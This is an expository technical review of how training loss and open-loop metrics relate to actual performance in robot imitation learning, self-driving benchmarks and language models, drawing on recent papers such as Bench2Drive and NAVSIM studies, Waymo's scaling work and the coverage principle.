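Two other tests support this reading. In one, Pan and colleagues drew 64 actions from a flow policy in each state and had the robot carry out their average. Success fell only from 97% to 95% at pushing a T-shaped block, from 99% to 97% in the simulated kitchen, and from 80% to 76% at hanging up a tool. If the policy had been choosing between left and right, the average would have failed.

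They also replaced the human demonstrations with recordings of a deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state. Flow still beat regression, by 72% to 64%. With the human demonstrations it had won by 78% to 58%, so its advantage fell from 20 points to 8. Variety in the human data may therefore explain much of the original gap, but it can't explain all of it.

The two-step method needed both the noise in training and the second pass. Adding noise without a second pass gave the same results as regression, and a second pass without noise gave worse results. The noise probably helps because it trains the second pass on imperfect actions, and the first prediction it must correct is never perfect.

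Pan and colleagues report that regression, flow and the two-step policy predicted the expert's actions about equally well on held-out demonstrations, so held-out loss didn't reflect the advantage. When the researchers pushed the robot slightly away from the demonstrated path, flow and the two-step policy chose actions that were closer than regression's to combinations of the experts' actions in neighbouring states. Pan and colleagues suggest that this matters most in precise tasks, where errors in some directions are much more harmful than in others. They don't know why the training method has this effect.

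### How often demonstrations conflict

*Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) estimates how many distinct actions the demonstrations contain by grouping the action sequences that followed similar observations and counting the clusters. On four artificial navigation tasks with 2, 4, 16 and 16 valid routes, the estimates were 2.0, 4.0, 16.0 and 15.9. On five standard simulation benchmarks, the average estimates ranged from 1.0 to 1.2.

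An average near 1 may mean that demonstrators agreed, or that the dataset has too few similar observations to show a disagreement. In both cases, the policy rarely has to average two conflicting actions during training. Pan and colleagues give the second explanation for their results. A camera image contains so much detail that two demonstrations seldom start from the same observation, and a regression policy can learn to go left from one image and right from a slightly different one. In the simulated kitchen, their regression policies completed the subtasks in about as many different orders as the flow policies did.

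Squared error failed completely in tests where the demonstrations conflicted. The regression policy of Datres and colleagues never succeeded on any of the four navigation tasks. Averaging is especially hard to avoid in these tasks because the policy must plan the whole route from one image it sees at the start. But regression also scored 0% with a real surgical robot that could grasp tissue in two ways. For that task, the estimator found 1.5 to 2.3 clusters, depending on the length of the action sequence.

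A policy can avoid this failure without learning every good action. One of the generative policies in the tissue test learned only one of the two grasps and still succeeded 85% of the time. Learning many actions can also cause errors. A generative policy turns noise into actions. If it does so smoothly, some noise values between those for two good routes produce a path between the routes. On the two tasks with 16 routes, a flow policy found nearly all the routes but succeeded in only 47% and 41% of trials.

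The averaging argument is therefore correct about squared error, but it doesn't explain most of the success of generative policies on the usual benchmarks. A developer can check whether it applies by looking for similar observations followed by clearly different actions and asking whether the average of those actions would work. Datres and colleagues leave open whether large collections of real robot data contain more of these conflicts than the simulations do.

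### Compounding errors with continuous actions

Continuous actions also undermine the guarantee for log loss, because it depends on matching the expert's actions exactly, as Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) point out in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*. If the expert turns a wheel by 10 degrees and the policy turns it by 10.001, the prediction is almost perfect, but it counts as a disagreement in the theory. The paper gives an example in which a learner's average error shrinks like $1/n$ while the chance of an exact match stays at zero. Walker2d also has continuous actions, so the guarantee doesn't explain the good results there.

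With continuous actions, small errors can grow exponentially. Suppose a robot arm is slightly to one side of its path. Without correction, the offset shrinks by 20% at each step. The expert also moves the arm back by half the offset, which leaves 30% of it after each step. A policy that moves the arm by the same amount in the wrong direction leaves 130%, so an offset of 0.1 mm grows to 19 mm in 20 steps. If the expert's arm never left the path, the demonstrations don't show which direction is right.

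Simchowitz and colleagues construct a set of systems, each of which is stable if left alone and stable under its own expert, but can become unstable under the expert for a different system. The learner doesn't have enough data to tell which system it is controlling. It could avoid this instability by making no corrections, but then it would copy the expert badly on the demonstrations themselves.

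They prove that for some such problems, the cost of copying the expert is at least proportional to

$$\min\{1.05^H\varepsilon_n,\;c\},$$

where $\varepsilon_n$ is the prediction error that a good learner can reach on the expert's states. The ceiling $c$ depends on how smooth the learned policy is. Over 100 steps the error grows by a factor of about 130, and over 200 steps by about 17,000, unless it reaches the ceiling first.

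Changing the loss doesn't help, because the result holds for every training method that uses only recorded data, including methods that know the reward. It assumes that the trained policy is smooth, reacts only to the current state, and is either deterministic or adds the same noise everywhere. A developer who knew how the system responds to actions could choose a policy that keeps it stable. The policy's error on the task would then be at most a fixed multiple of its prediction error, however long the trial. If the system is unstable when left alone, the error grows exponentially in the worst case for any kind of policy trained on such recordings.

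The theorem for stable systems doesn't cover diffusion policies, because their randomness varies with the state. It also doesn't cover policies that use action chunking, which means predicting several actions at once and carrying them out before looking at the state again. During a chunk, the policy can't react in the wrong direction to its own errors, and a stable system has time to settle.

Simchowitz and colleagues tried these policies on one of their difficult systems. A regression policy's errors grew quickly, a diffusion policy did better, and diffusion with chunks of four or eight actions did better still. But all of them eventually did worse than random actions or no action, whose errors were larger at first but didn't accumulate. The expert in this test always took the same action in a given state, so the diffusion policy's advantage over regression didn't come from choosing between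 several good actions.

More varied demonstrations are another remedy. In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the expert keeps the system stable and the demonstrations are spread widely enough over its states, errors in ordinary behaviour cloning compound only to a limited extent, even in a system that would be unstable without control. Demonstrations that started a few millimetres to either side of the path would show the robot arm which way to correct.

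## Driving models scored on prediction and on driving

Driving models also learn largely from demonstrations, and every recorded trip by a human driver adds more. Developers can use the same recordings for open-loop tests, which require far fewer resources than closed-loop tests in a simulator. When models differ in design, the two kinds of test give different results about which is best, but the results agree much better when the models differ only in size and training.

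### Path error and driving score

The usual open-loop measure is average displacement error. If $y_t$ is the car's recorded position at time $t$ and $\hat y_t$ is the predicted one, the error over $T$ time steps is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|\hat y_t-y_t\|.$$

The measure doesn't depend on what lies around the path. Suppose a human driver stops 2 metres behind a parked van. A plan that stops 3 metres earlier ends 3 metres from the recorded position, while a plan that continues 2.5 metres further ends closer to it but hits the van.

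Bench2Drive, a widely used closed-loop benchmark, has 220 short routes in the CARLA driving simulator, where the traffic reacts to the car. Each route has a difficult situation, such as a merge or a sudden obstacle. The driving score for a route is the percentage of it that the car completes, multiplied by a penalty factor for each infraction. The factor is 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light, so a car that finishes the route but does each once scores 42.

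*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, gives several reasons why the two kinds of score disagree. An open-loop test uses only situations that the human driver reached, so it leaves out the compounding errors that affect policies trained by imitation. It often counts a different but equally good manoeuvre as a mistake, and the other road users don't react to what the model plans. Closed-loop results also depend on the controller that turns a planned path into steering and braking.

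The controller can have a large effect on driving performance. *Hydra-NeXt* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists two versions of a model called TCP, both with a path error of 1.70 metres. The version that drives only by following its predicted path has a driving score of 36.8, while the version that combines the path with directly predicted controls has a score of 23.6.

### How path error lost its standing

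Doubts about path error grew in 2023, when the method that ranked first on the open-loop part of the nuPlan planning challenge drove poorly in closed loop. Researchers also found that a simple network could match the best path errors on nuScenes, a popular set of recordings, using only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no information about the road or traffic.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *iPad* that about 75% of nuScenes scenes involve straight driving, where continuing at the current speed is nearly always right. They also list closed-loop results on Bench2Drive for AD-MLP, a network that skips perception. It completed none of the routes successfully and had a driving score of 18. Its path error on Bench2Drive was 3.64 metres, the worst in their comparison, so harder recordings would have exposed this particular failure even without a simulator.

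Even with better recordings, path error isn't a good way to rank more capable models. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used Li and colleagues' published table to compare path error with driving score for seven methods, and reported a rank correlation of −0.36. A rank correlation compares two orderings, and −1 here would mean that methods with smaller errors always drove better. Recalculating the correlation from the seven pairs of numbers gives −0.14. With so few methods, it would have to reach about −0.79 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. There was therefore no reliable relation in this comparison, but seven methods are too few to rule out a moderate one.

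In the table, Hydra-NeXt has a better driving score than Hydra-MDP, the earlier model it extends, but a larger path error. Li and colleagues built Hydra-NeXt by adding one component that predicts steering, throttle and brake directly, and another that fits the plan to movements a car can physically make. The driving score rose from 52.8 to 65.9, and the path error rose from 0.82 to 0.92 metres.

### Scoring collisions and progress

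NAVSIM, a newer open-loop benchmark, replaces the distance from the human path with a score for what the plan would lead to. The model makes one four-second plan, a simulated car follows it, and the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score is

$$\mathrm{NC}\times\mathrm{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\mathrm{TTC}+5\,\mathrm{EP}+2\,\mathrm{C}}{12}.$$

NC stands for no at-fault collisions and DAC for staying on the drivable area. Both multiply the rest of the score, so a violation can reduce the total to zero. The rest is a weighted average of the time margin before a possible collision (TTC), progress along the route (EP) and comfort (C).

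Wang and colleagues found eight methods with published results on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.90, and only 3 of the 28 pairs of methods were in opposite orders. Among the components of the NAVSIM score, progress had the highest correlation with the Bench2Drive driving score, at 0.83, and avoiding collisions had the lowest, at 0.45. All eight methods scored between 97.8 and 99.5 for avoiding collisions, so that component could barely distinguish them. The product of just three components (avoiding collisions, staying in the drivable area and progress) also had a correlation of 0.90 with the driving score.

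The high correlation depends partly on the wide range of methods. SafeDrive, iPad and SparseDriveV2 have NAVSIM scores of 91.6, 91.7 and 92.0, but their driving scores are 67, 65 and 89. Wang and colleagues didn't include iPad, and adding it to their eight methods lowers the correlation to 0.83. The NAVSIM score can distinguish a weak method from a strong one, but a difference of half a point is little help in choosing between two leading methods.

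The data have other limits. The figures come from published tables, usually of single runs, and repeating a Bench2Drive test with a different random seed can change the driving score by about 5 points. The methods differ in their cameras, sensors and network sizes as well as in how they plan. All the closed-loop results come from one simulator. A method's two scores can also come from separately trained models. For example, Guo and colleagues trained iPad on real recordings for NAVSIM and on simulated driving for Bench2Drive.

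Developers have also begun to train on the NAVSIM score. iPad proposes 64 paths, learns to predict each one's score under the benchmark's own formula, and follows the path with the highest predicted score. This brings the training objective closer to safe driving than copying human drivers alone does, but it makes the benchmark a less independent check. A method can learn to do well with traffic that never reacts. If it cuts in front of another car, the recorded car carries on, whereas a simulated one might brake or swerve.

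### The SafeDrive inversion

A proxy that penalises caution too lightly can rank a slow driver too high. On NAVSIM, a slow car that makes only 80% of the possible progress but is otherwise perfect scores 91.7, while a faster car that makes full progress but causes a collision in 10% of tests scores 90. Under the stricter of Bench2Drive's two scoring protocols, each infraction for driving too slowly multiplies the driving score by 0.7, so the slow car scores 70 if it gets one such penalty on every route. The faster car scores 96 if it finishes every route but hits a vehicle on 10% of them.

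The order reverses because the two benchmarks penalize delay and crashes differently. A passenger might well prefer the slow car, so the driving score is also a proxy for good driving.

Wang and colleagues think that something like this happened to SafeDrive, which ranks third of the eight methods on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive. The model, described in *SafeDrive* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2026), estimates the risk of colliding with each nearby road user at each moment of a proposed path. On NAVSIM it had only 61 collisions in 12,146 scenes and scored best of the eight on collisions, drivable area and time margin. According to Wang and colleagues, SafeDrive loses points in closed loop because of this caution, since a slow car gets penalties and may run out of time. They describe how a small delay could grow if the car misses a green light, waits through the red one and falls further behind.

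Their own figures don't support this explanation well. SafeDrive has a higher progress score on NAVSIM (84.3) than the two methods that overtake it, Hydra-NeXt (81.8) and VADv2 (82.3). The driving scores in the comparison also come from the more lenient protocol, which reports slow driving separately and relaxes the time limit. The protocol matters a good deal, since Hydra-NeXt scores 73.9 under the lenient one and 65.9 under the strict one.

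SafeDrive could still be too hesitant when traffic reacts, for example by waiting for a gap that never opens, but nobody has shown that this caused its lower rank. Caution can't explain iPad's similar drop in rank, because iPad had the highest average speed relative to nearby vehicles in Guo and colleagues' comparison.

### More accurate predictions for the same planner

Many self-driving systems use one model to predict where other road users will go and a separate planner to choose the car's path. Developers of prediction models compete on public leaderboards, where entries often differ by only a few centimetres of prediction error. In *Closing the Loop*, Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) tested whether such small gains in accuracy improve driving.

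The study paired each prediction model with two planners. The single-path planner uses only the most likely predicted path of each road user. The contingency planner prepares for several possible paths and delays committing to one. The prediction models included three large networks, a smaller version of each, and simple rules that extend a road user's current motion. A perfect predictor, which replayed the road users' actual motion, set the upper limit on accuracy.

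The table shows the average distance between the true path and the closest of six predicted paths, measured on held-out data similar to the training data. The driving scores range from 0 to 1.

| Prediction model | Error (metres) | Score, single-path planner | Score, contingency planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictions | 0 | 0.746 | 0.881 |
| Wayformer | 0.50 | 0.654 | 0.837 |
| Wayformer-Mini | 0.53 | 0.693 | 0.836 |
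| MTR | 0.60 | 0.697 | 0.818 |
| MTR-Mini | 0.64 | 0.697 | 0.850 |
| Autobot | 0.60 | 0.585 | 0.790 |
| Autobot-Mini | 1.20 | 0.580 | 0.805 |
| Simple motion rules | 2.23 or 3.89 | 0.697 | 0.748 |

Changing the planner affected the score more than changing the network did. With the single-path planner, the simple rules did as well as the best networks, and even perfect predictions added only 0.05 to the score. With the contingency planner, every network beat the simple rules, but the networks' ranking by score didn't match their ranking by accuracy. MTR-Mini scored highest of the six, although it has 86% fewer parameters than MTR and a slightly larger prediction error.

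The error measure also leaves out things that a planner needs. A model gets full credit if any of its six predictions is right, but if it gives that prediction a low probability, the single-path planner uses a wrong one instead. The measure also leaves out how much predictions change from one moment to the next, and Autobot's changed about twice as much as those of the better networks. If a cyclist's most likely path keeps switching between turning and going straight, the single-path planner has to keep changing its plan.

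Bouzidi and colleagues used only 50 scenes, which they chose because the car had to interact with another road user. An at-fault collision gives a scene a score of zero, so a single collision can lower the average by up to 0.02. With the contingency planner, MTR had four collisions and MTR-Mini had one. That could account for the whole difference between their scores, so the results don't show that smaller networks drive better. The results suggest that a few centimetres of prediction accuracy matter little here, because driving with the contingency planner stayed about equally good until the prediction error during the simulation reached roughly 1.3 metres. The other road users replayed their recorded movements, so the study doesn't show how the combinations of prediction model and planner would cope with traffic that reacts to the car.

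### Waymo's scaling study

Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, reached a more favourable conclusion about training loss. They work at Waymo, which operates self-driving taxis, and had data from 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers. Their models receive five seconds of history and predict the movements of up to eight road users over the next eleven seconds. The models choose each small movement from a fixed set, as a language model chooses each word, and training minimises log loss on these choices.

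The researchers trained 84 models with the same basic architecture, ranging from 0.9 million to 118 million parameters, on computing budgets that spanned more than two orders of magnitude. The log loss and path error of the best model at each budget both fell as the budget grew.

To test driving, Baniodeh and colleagues gave the models a route to follow and fine-tuned them briefly, using the same amount of computing for each. In 30-second simulations, each model proposed 128 paths and the system chose one, favoring paths that were close to the others and adding a bonus for progress. The car followed that path for a tenth of a second before the model planned again. Some of the other road users moved as they had in recordings, while others reacted to the traffic around them.

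The size of the progress bonus was tuned separately for each model, so that all of them were about equally assertive. This removed one of the differences that complicate comparisons such as SafeDrive's. A test counted as a failure if the car caused a collision, or if it made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. The number of failures fell steadily as the training budget grew, along with the log loss. Baniodeh and colleagues fitted the relation

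$$\eta(C)=aC^b+K,$$

where $\eta$ is the number of failures, $C$ is the computing budget, $b$ is negative, and $K$ is the number of failures that more computing wouldn't remove. They caution that the range of budgets is too small to establish a law of this form.

Two of the three kinds of failure are departures from the human driver's progress, so the test partly measures imitation, which the log loss also measures. This overlap may explain some of the agreement. Waymo's *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* says the result suggests that more data and computing can improve real-world performance, but the closed-loop tests took place in simulation, so the evidence is weaker than the company's summary implies.

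### Why loss ranks sizes better than designs

Both sets of results can hold if different designs make different kinds of error. Suppose only part of a model's path error is dangerous, such as braking too late, and the rest is harmless, such as driving slightly to one side of the human's path. The dangerous part might be 10% of the error in one design and 40% in another.

| Model | Path error (metres) | Dangerous part (metres) |
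|---|---|---|
| First design, small | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| First design, large | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| Second design, small | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Second design, large | 0.7 | 0.28 |

Within each design, the model with the smaller error is safer, but the model with the smallest error overall is more dangerous than either model of the first design. The same argument applies to log loss, and a similar question arises when developers compare language models by their loss.

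The argument assumes that the dangerous share stays about the same as a model grows. Waymo's results are consistent with this for one architecture, one kind of data and one way of choosing a path. Wang and colleagues cite the Waymo study as showing that the relation doesn't hold across architectures, but Baniodeh and colleagues tested only one. The evidence that it doesn't hold comes from comparisons like those on Bench2Drive, where many things change at once.

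MTR and MTR-Mini are at most a weak counterexample. They share a design, and the larger model, MTR, didn't drive better. But its small advantage in accuracy disappeared on the nuPlan recordings from which the driving tests came, where both models had an error of 0.64 metres. Waymo's models covered a far wider range of sizes and budgets, which makes a trend easier to detect.

A developer who is enlarging one model can therefore use held-out loss as a guide, with occasional closed-loop tests to check that lower loss still goes with better driving. This may no longer be true after a change to the architecture, the loss function or the planner, so the developer then needs new closed-loop tests.

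### Vision-language models

Some developers now build driving systems on vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. The open-loop test for these systems is often a set of questions about traffic scenes. *DriveHierarchy* (2026) reports tests of 15 such models on 14,000 questions and on 100 simulated scenarios in which they had to control the car.

The questions tested perception of a single moment, such as how far away a car was; memory, which required combining several camera views or moments; and reasoning about what would happen next. The rank correlations with closed-loop driving were 0.664 for perception, 0.596 for memory and 0.418 for reasoning. With 15 models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.52 to be significant at the 5% level, so the figure for reasoning could be due to chance. ReasonDrive, a model specialised for driving, scored highest, at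 78.9%, on predicting what other road users would do, but came fourth in driving.

Nearly all the models drove very badly. On the closed-loop score, which multiplies route completion, safety and efficiency, the best model averaged 12.6 and the median was 1.1, although the best model averaged 43.9 on one type of scenario. The correlations therefore mostly describe differences between models that drove badly, and may not hold for models that drive competently.

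*DriveHierarchy* also fine-tuned Qwen3-VL 8B on the kinds of question where it was furthest behind the best model. Its driving score rose, even though the fine-tuning included no closed-loop driving.

| Fine-tuning questions | Closed-loop score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9 |
| Perception | 4.9 |
| Memory | 5.2 |
| Reasoning | 4.6 |
| All of these | 8.0 |

Three quite different sets of questions produced almost the same gain. The model trained on reasoning questions had a driving score about five times as high, although it got worse at most of the perception questions. Some of the gain may therefore come from something the sets share, such as practice with traffic images or with giving answers in a fixed format. Fine-tuning on the same images with unrelated questions would help separate these explanations.

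### Learning from closed-loop driving

Closed-loop fine-tuning lets a model drive in a simulator and trains it on the situations it reaches. DAgger similarly trains a model on the situations it reaches, using labels from an expert. Several methods on Bench2Drive use closed-loop experience less directly, by learning from Think2Drive, an expert that learned to drive in the simulator by reinforcement learning and produced the benchmark's training data. A model can copy the expert's actions and also learn to reproduce some of its internal features, which is called feature distillation.

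In the results Guo and colleagues list, distillation raised the driving score of the path-following version of TCP from 49.3 to 59.9 and the share of routes it completed successfully from 20% to 30%. Both versions learned from the expert's recorded driving, so the difference measures only what the features added, not what the model would gain by practising in the simulator. The path error also fell, from 1.96 to 1.70 metres, so in this case the open-loop test ranked the two versions correctly. Li and colleagues point out that real-world recordings don't contain such features, which limits the method to simulated experts.

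## Language-model loss and the ability to solve problems

A language model learns to continue text much as Waymo's models learn to continue a drive. Developers split a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model gives a probability to every possible next token at each position. Training on this text, known as pretraining, minimises the average log loss. For a prompt $x$ followed by tokens $y_1,\dots,y_H$, the loss is

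$$-\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log p(y_h\,|\,x,y_1,\dots,y_{h-1}).$$

Every token counts equally in this average, but a few tokens may decide whether an answer is right. Suppose a solution to a maths problem has 200 tokens. Four of them are decisions, such as which formula to use, and a wrong choice at any of the four makes the answer wrong. The other 196 affect only the wording. One model gives the recorded token a probability of 0.9 at the routine positions and 0.5 at the decisions, so its average loss is 0.117. Another gives 0.92 and 0.3, for a lower average loss of 0.106. But the first model gets all four decisions right in 6.3% of attempts, and the second in only 0.8%.

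In practice a larger model trained on more text usually improves at both kinds of token, so loss and ability tend to improve together.

### Pretraining loss and downstream tasks

Developers can often forecast the pretraining loss of a large model from the losses of small ones. They would also like to forecast its performance on downstream tasks, the exams, puzzles and programming problems that people use to test it. In the best case, a task score $y$ follows a simple curve,

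$$y=a\,e^{cx}+b,$$

where $x$ is the loss on held-out text. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, went back to an earlier study of 46 tasks and found that only 18 of them, or 39%, followed such a curve closely. On the others, scores fell as the loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or showed no clear trend. The 39% measures how often a developer can extrapolate, which is a stricter test than whether a lower loss helps. A task on which scores jump at some point fails the test, even though models with lower loss do better at it.

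The relation between loss and task performance also depends on the text used to measure the loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho compared models trained on two different web collections. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages, both groups of models followed the same curve of performance against loss when they measured loss on ordinary web text. When they measured it on program code, one collection appeared much better. On CoQA, a set of questions asked in conversation, switching to code reversed which collection looked better, probably because a model can lower its loss on code by learning things that don't help it hold a conversation.

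Small changes to the test can have a similar effect. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, followed a clean curve in one study but rose and fell in another that used fewer answer choices. Performance on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed to have no trend in one study only because the models in that study had such similar losses.

Loss predicts ability better when the pretraining data stay the same. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, rely on a 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who found that models trained on the same data have equal abilities if they have equal loss, even if they differ in size, architecture or how they split text into tokens. This only partly agrees with the driving results, where changing the architecture was enough to make loss an unreliable predictor of performance.

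Language models with lower pretraining loss usually do better on downstream tasks, but not always. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compared models that differed only in weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at each training step. In all five groups of models, some with lower loss did better downstream, but in three groups, some with lower loss did worse. The amount of weight decay that gave the lowest pretraining loss didn't always give the best final model.

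Liu and colleagues reported in 2023 that models with identical loss can differ in downstream accuracy. They attributed the difference to flatness, which is how little a model's loss rises when its parameters change slightly. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested this idea on fine-tuned models. Among models with matched loss, flatness did not reliably predict which would do better, so the cause of the remaining differences is still unclear, at least after fine-tuning.

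### Two audits of loss as a guide

Two studies from 2026 measured how well loss ranks training set-ups, and got opposite results. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding–Generation Trade-Off?*, trained small transformers to draw pictures made of 25 coloured cells from descriptions and to answer questions about such pictures. They tried seven ways of combining the two training signals, with three mixtures of data and three random seeds, for a total of 63 configurations.

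The rank correlation between a model's final loss and its average accuracy on the two tasks was −0.93, so the models with the lowest losses were nearly always the most accurate. The model with the lower loss was worse on one task and no better on the other in only 4.6% of pairs. However, the loss a quarter of the way through training had a correlation of only −0.42 with final accuracy. A developer who stopped the runs with high losses at that point would have discarded some that would have become accurate.

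This was a favourable case for using loss to measure problem-solving ability, because each answer is a single token and the description determines the colour of every cell, which leaves little of the harmless variation in wording found in ordinary text. The models were also tiny, with 3.2 to 6.7 million parameters.

In the other audit, *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences*, Brüel Gabrielsson (2026) trained about 600 recommender models on shoppers' searches, views, clicks and purchases. The models predict the next event as a language model predicts the next token, but the catalogue has around 100 million possible events, so calculating a probability for each one takes too much compute. A version of the loss that needs less compute compares the true next event only with the other events in the same training batch.

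Popular events turn up in the batch more often, and this distorts the result. Let $p(y)$ be the true probability of event $y$ and $q(y)$ its share of the comparison set. Without a correction, the scores that minimise the cheap loss are proportional to

$$\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}.$$

Suppose a shopper has a 20% chance of buying bread next and a 4% chance of buying saffron. Bread makes up 10% of the comparison set and saffron 0.1%. Dividing each item's chance by its share gives 2 for bread and 40 for saffron, so the model scores saffron 20 times as high as bread, although the shopper is five times as likely to buy bread.

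To reduce this distortion, developers add random catalogue items to the comparison set in a second stage of training. Brüel Gabrielsson varied the number of added items from 0 to 2 million. In the runs with the most compute, the small-batch loss had a correlation of −0.95 with the loss over the full catalogue, so a developer who used the small-batch loss to choose the number would have picked one of the worst settings. Ranking measures computed on the same small batches had correlations of 0.90 and 0.95 with their full-catalogue versions.

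Even the full-catalogue loss did not always predict ranking quality. At the smallest budget, settings with lower loss tended to put the right item in the top ten less often. At a budget a thousand times larger, settings with lower loss always did so more often. When Brüel Gabrielsson instead varied the model's architecture or size, lower loss nearly always meant better rankings. The results come from one company's data, and many of the settings performed almost equally well, so noise could easily change their order.

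### Coverage

*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation of why minimising loss produces models that can solve problems, even though loss is an uneven guide to that ability. The explanation applies to tasks in which a program can recognise a good answer. In best-of-N selection, the model writes $N$ answers and the program picks the best, so the model only needs to give right answers a probability of about $1/N$ for one to be likely to appear.

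Coverage measures how often the model falls short of this. Let $\pi(y|x)$ be the true probability of the response $y$ to the prompt $x$, and $\hat\pi(y|x)$ the model's. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N=\Pr_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\hat\pi(y|x)}\ge N\right].$$

This is the share of true responses to which the model gives at most $1/N$ of the probability they should have. A lower number is better, despite the name.

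Suppose each problem has exactly one acceptable response, which the true distribution always gives. $\mathrm{Cov}_{100}$ is then the share of problems on which the model gives that response a probability of 1% or less. On the remaining problems, 300 attempts will include it at least 95% of the time. If the model gives it a probability of 0.01%, 300 attempts will include it only 3% of the time. Chen, Huang and colleagues prove more generally that when the number of attempts is proportional to $N$, best-of-N falls short of the reference distribution by about $\mathrm{Cov}_N$. Good coverage is therefore necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to succeed. If only the final answer matters, and many lines of reasoning lead to it, the model needs to cover only the answer, which is easier.

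The training text must also contain good responses. If 10% of the responses in the text are correct and the model fails to cover 1% of all the responses, the ones it misses could all be correct. The model could then fail on as many as 10% of the problems.

### Why coverage can improve faster than loss

The KL divergence, the part of the log loss that a better model could remove, is the average of $\log(\pi/\hat\pi)$. Coverage depends only on how often that logarithm reaches $\log N$. A low divergence guarantees good coverage, because for $N$ of at least $e$,

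$$\mathrm{Cov}_N\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)}{\log(N/e)}.$$

With a divergence of 1 nat and $N=1{,}000$, the limit is 17%. But at 0.02 nats per token, a 1,000-token response has a divergence of 20 nats, and the inequality guarantees nothing unless $N$ exceeds a billion.

A model can still have good coverage when the divergence is high, because a few responses can account for all of the divergence. Suppose one response in 1,000 uses an unusual method, and the model learns from 500 examples. There is a 61% chance that none of the examples uses the method, and maximum likelihood can then give the method a probability of zero. This makes the divergence infinite, even though the model fails to cover only 0.1% of responses.

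Chen, Huang and colleagues use the shape of log loss to prove that maximum likelihood limits such failures. On each training response that the model fails to cover, its loss is at least $\log N$ nats higher than the true distribution's. The model with the highest likelihood must fit the training data at least as well as the true distribution does, so it has to make up those nats on other responses. It can fit those better than the true distribution by luck, but with high probability only by a limited amount. If that amount is 69 nats, the model can fail to cover at most about 10 training responses when $N=1{,}000$ ($\log N \approx 6.9$) and about 5 when $N$ is a million, however long the responses are.

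The resulting bound for $n$ training responses has roughly the form

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N\lesssim\frac{C_{\text{fine}}}{n\log N}+\frac{C_{\text{coarse}}+\log(1/\delta)}{n},$$

and holds with probability at least $1-\delta$. $C_{\text{fine}}$ is the logarithm of the number of models it takes to approximate every model in the class closely. $C_{\text{coarse}}$ is the same for much rougher approximations, and it shrinks as $N$ grows. The bound has no separate factor for the length of the response, although a class of models for longer responses may be larger. By contrast, Chen, Huang and colleagues give an example in which the divergence of any model that training selects from the class can grow in proportion to length. This is what they mean by saying that coverage generalises faster than cross-entropy.

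For one simplified class of models, they also replace the total number of tokens with a measure of how many are hard to predict. If the wording of the 200-token solution is predictable, this measure would count mainly the tokens whose continuation is uncertain.

The experiments used a graph-reasoning task. The final divergence grew in proportion to response length, while coverage stayed about the same. In one run the divergence kept falling throughout training, but coverage eventually got worse. For large $N$, coverage predicted best-of-N success better than the divergence did. The checkpoint with the lowest loss could therefore be worse than another checkpoint.

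A developer can't calculate coverage directly, because the true probabilities are unknown. Chen, Huang and colleagues propose a tournament instead. The developer compares each checkpoint with every other one and counts the held-out responses to which the other checkpoint gives at least $N$ times as high a probability. Each checkpoint's score is its largest count from any one comparison, and the developer chooses the checkpoint with the lowest score.

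This is the best current account of why likelihood training works despite the mismatch, because it explains how a model can be useful even when its loss over a whole response is large. The main theorem applies to an idealised case in which the model class is well-specified and training finds the exact maximum of the likelihood. With ordinary gradient descent in a single pass over the data, coverage can still get worse as responses get longer, though in theory rescaling the gradients fixes this. Coverage also helps only someone who can recognise the right answer among many.

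### More training, fewer problems solved

Pass@N is the chance that at least one of $N$ attempts is right. It equals the success rate of best-of-$N$ with a perfect checker, and it can rank models differently from single-attempt accuracy.

Suppose one model is certain of the right answer on 60% of problems and gives it a probability of 0.1% on the rest. Another gives the right answer a probability of 30% on every problem. At one attempt the first model scores 60% and the second 30%. At 16 attempts the first scores

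$$0.6+0.4\,(1-0.999^{16})\approx 61\%,$$

and the second scores $1-0.7^{16}$, or 99.7%. The second model is already ahead at three attempts.

In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (2025), Chen, Raventós and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning can push a model towards the first pattern. They fine-tuned Meta's language model Llama 3 8B on 12,000 competition problems from the MATH collection and tested it on 500 others. The model learned to give the answer without writing out its reasoning.

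| Passes through the data | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 256 attempts | About 4,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

Each further pass raised accuracy with one attempt and lowered it with 256 attempts. A larger, 70-billion-parameter version of the model behaved similarly. Many MATH answers are short, so some successes with thousands of attempts may be lucky guesses, but luck doesn't explain why successes became rarer.

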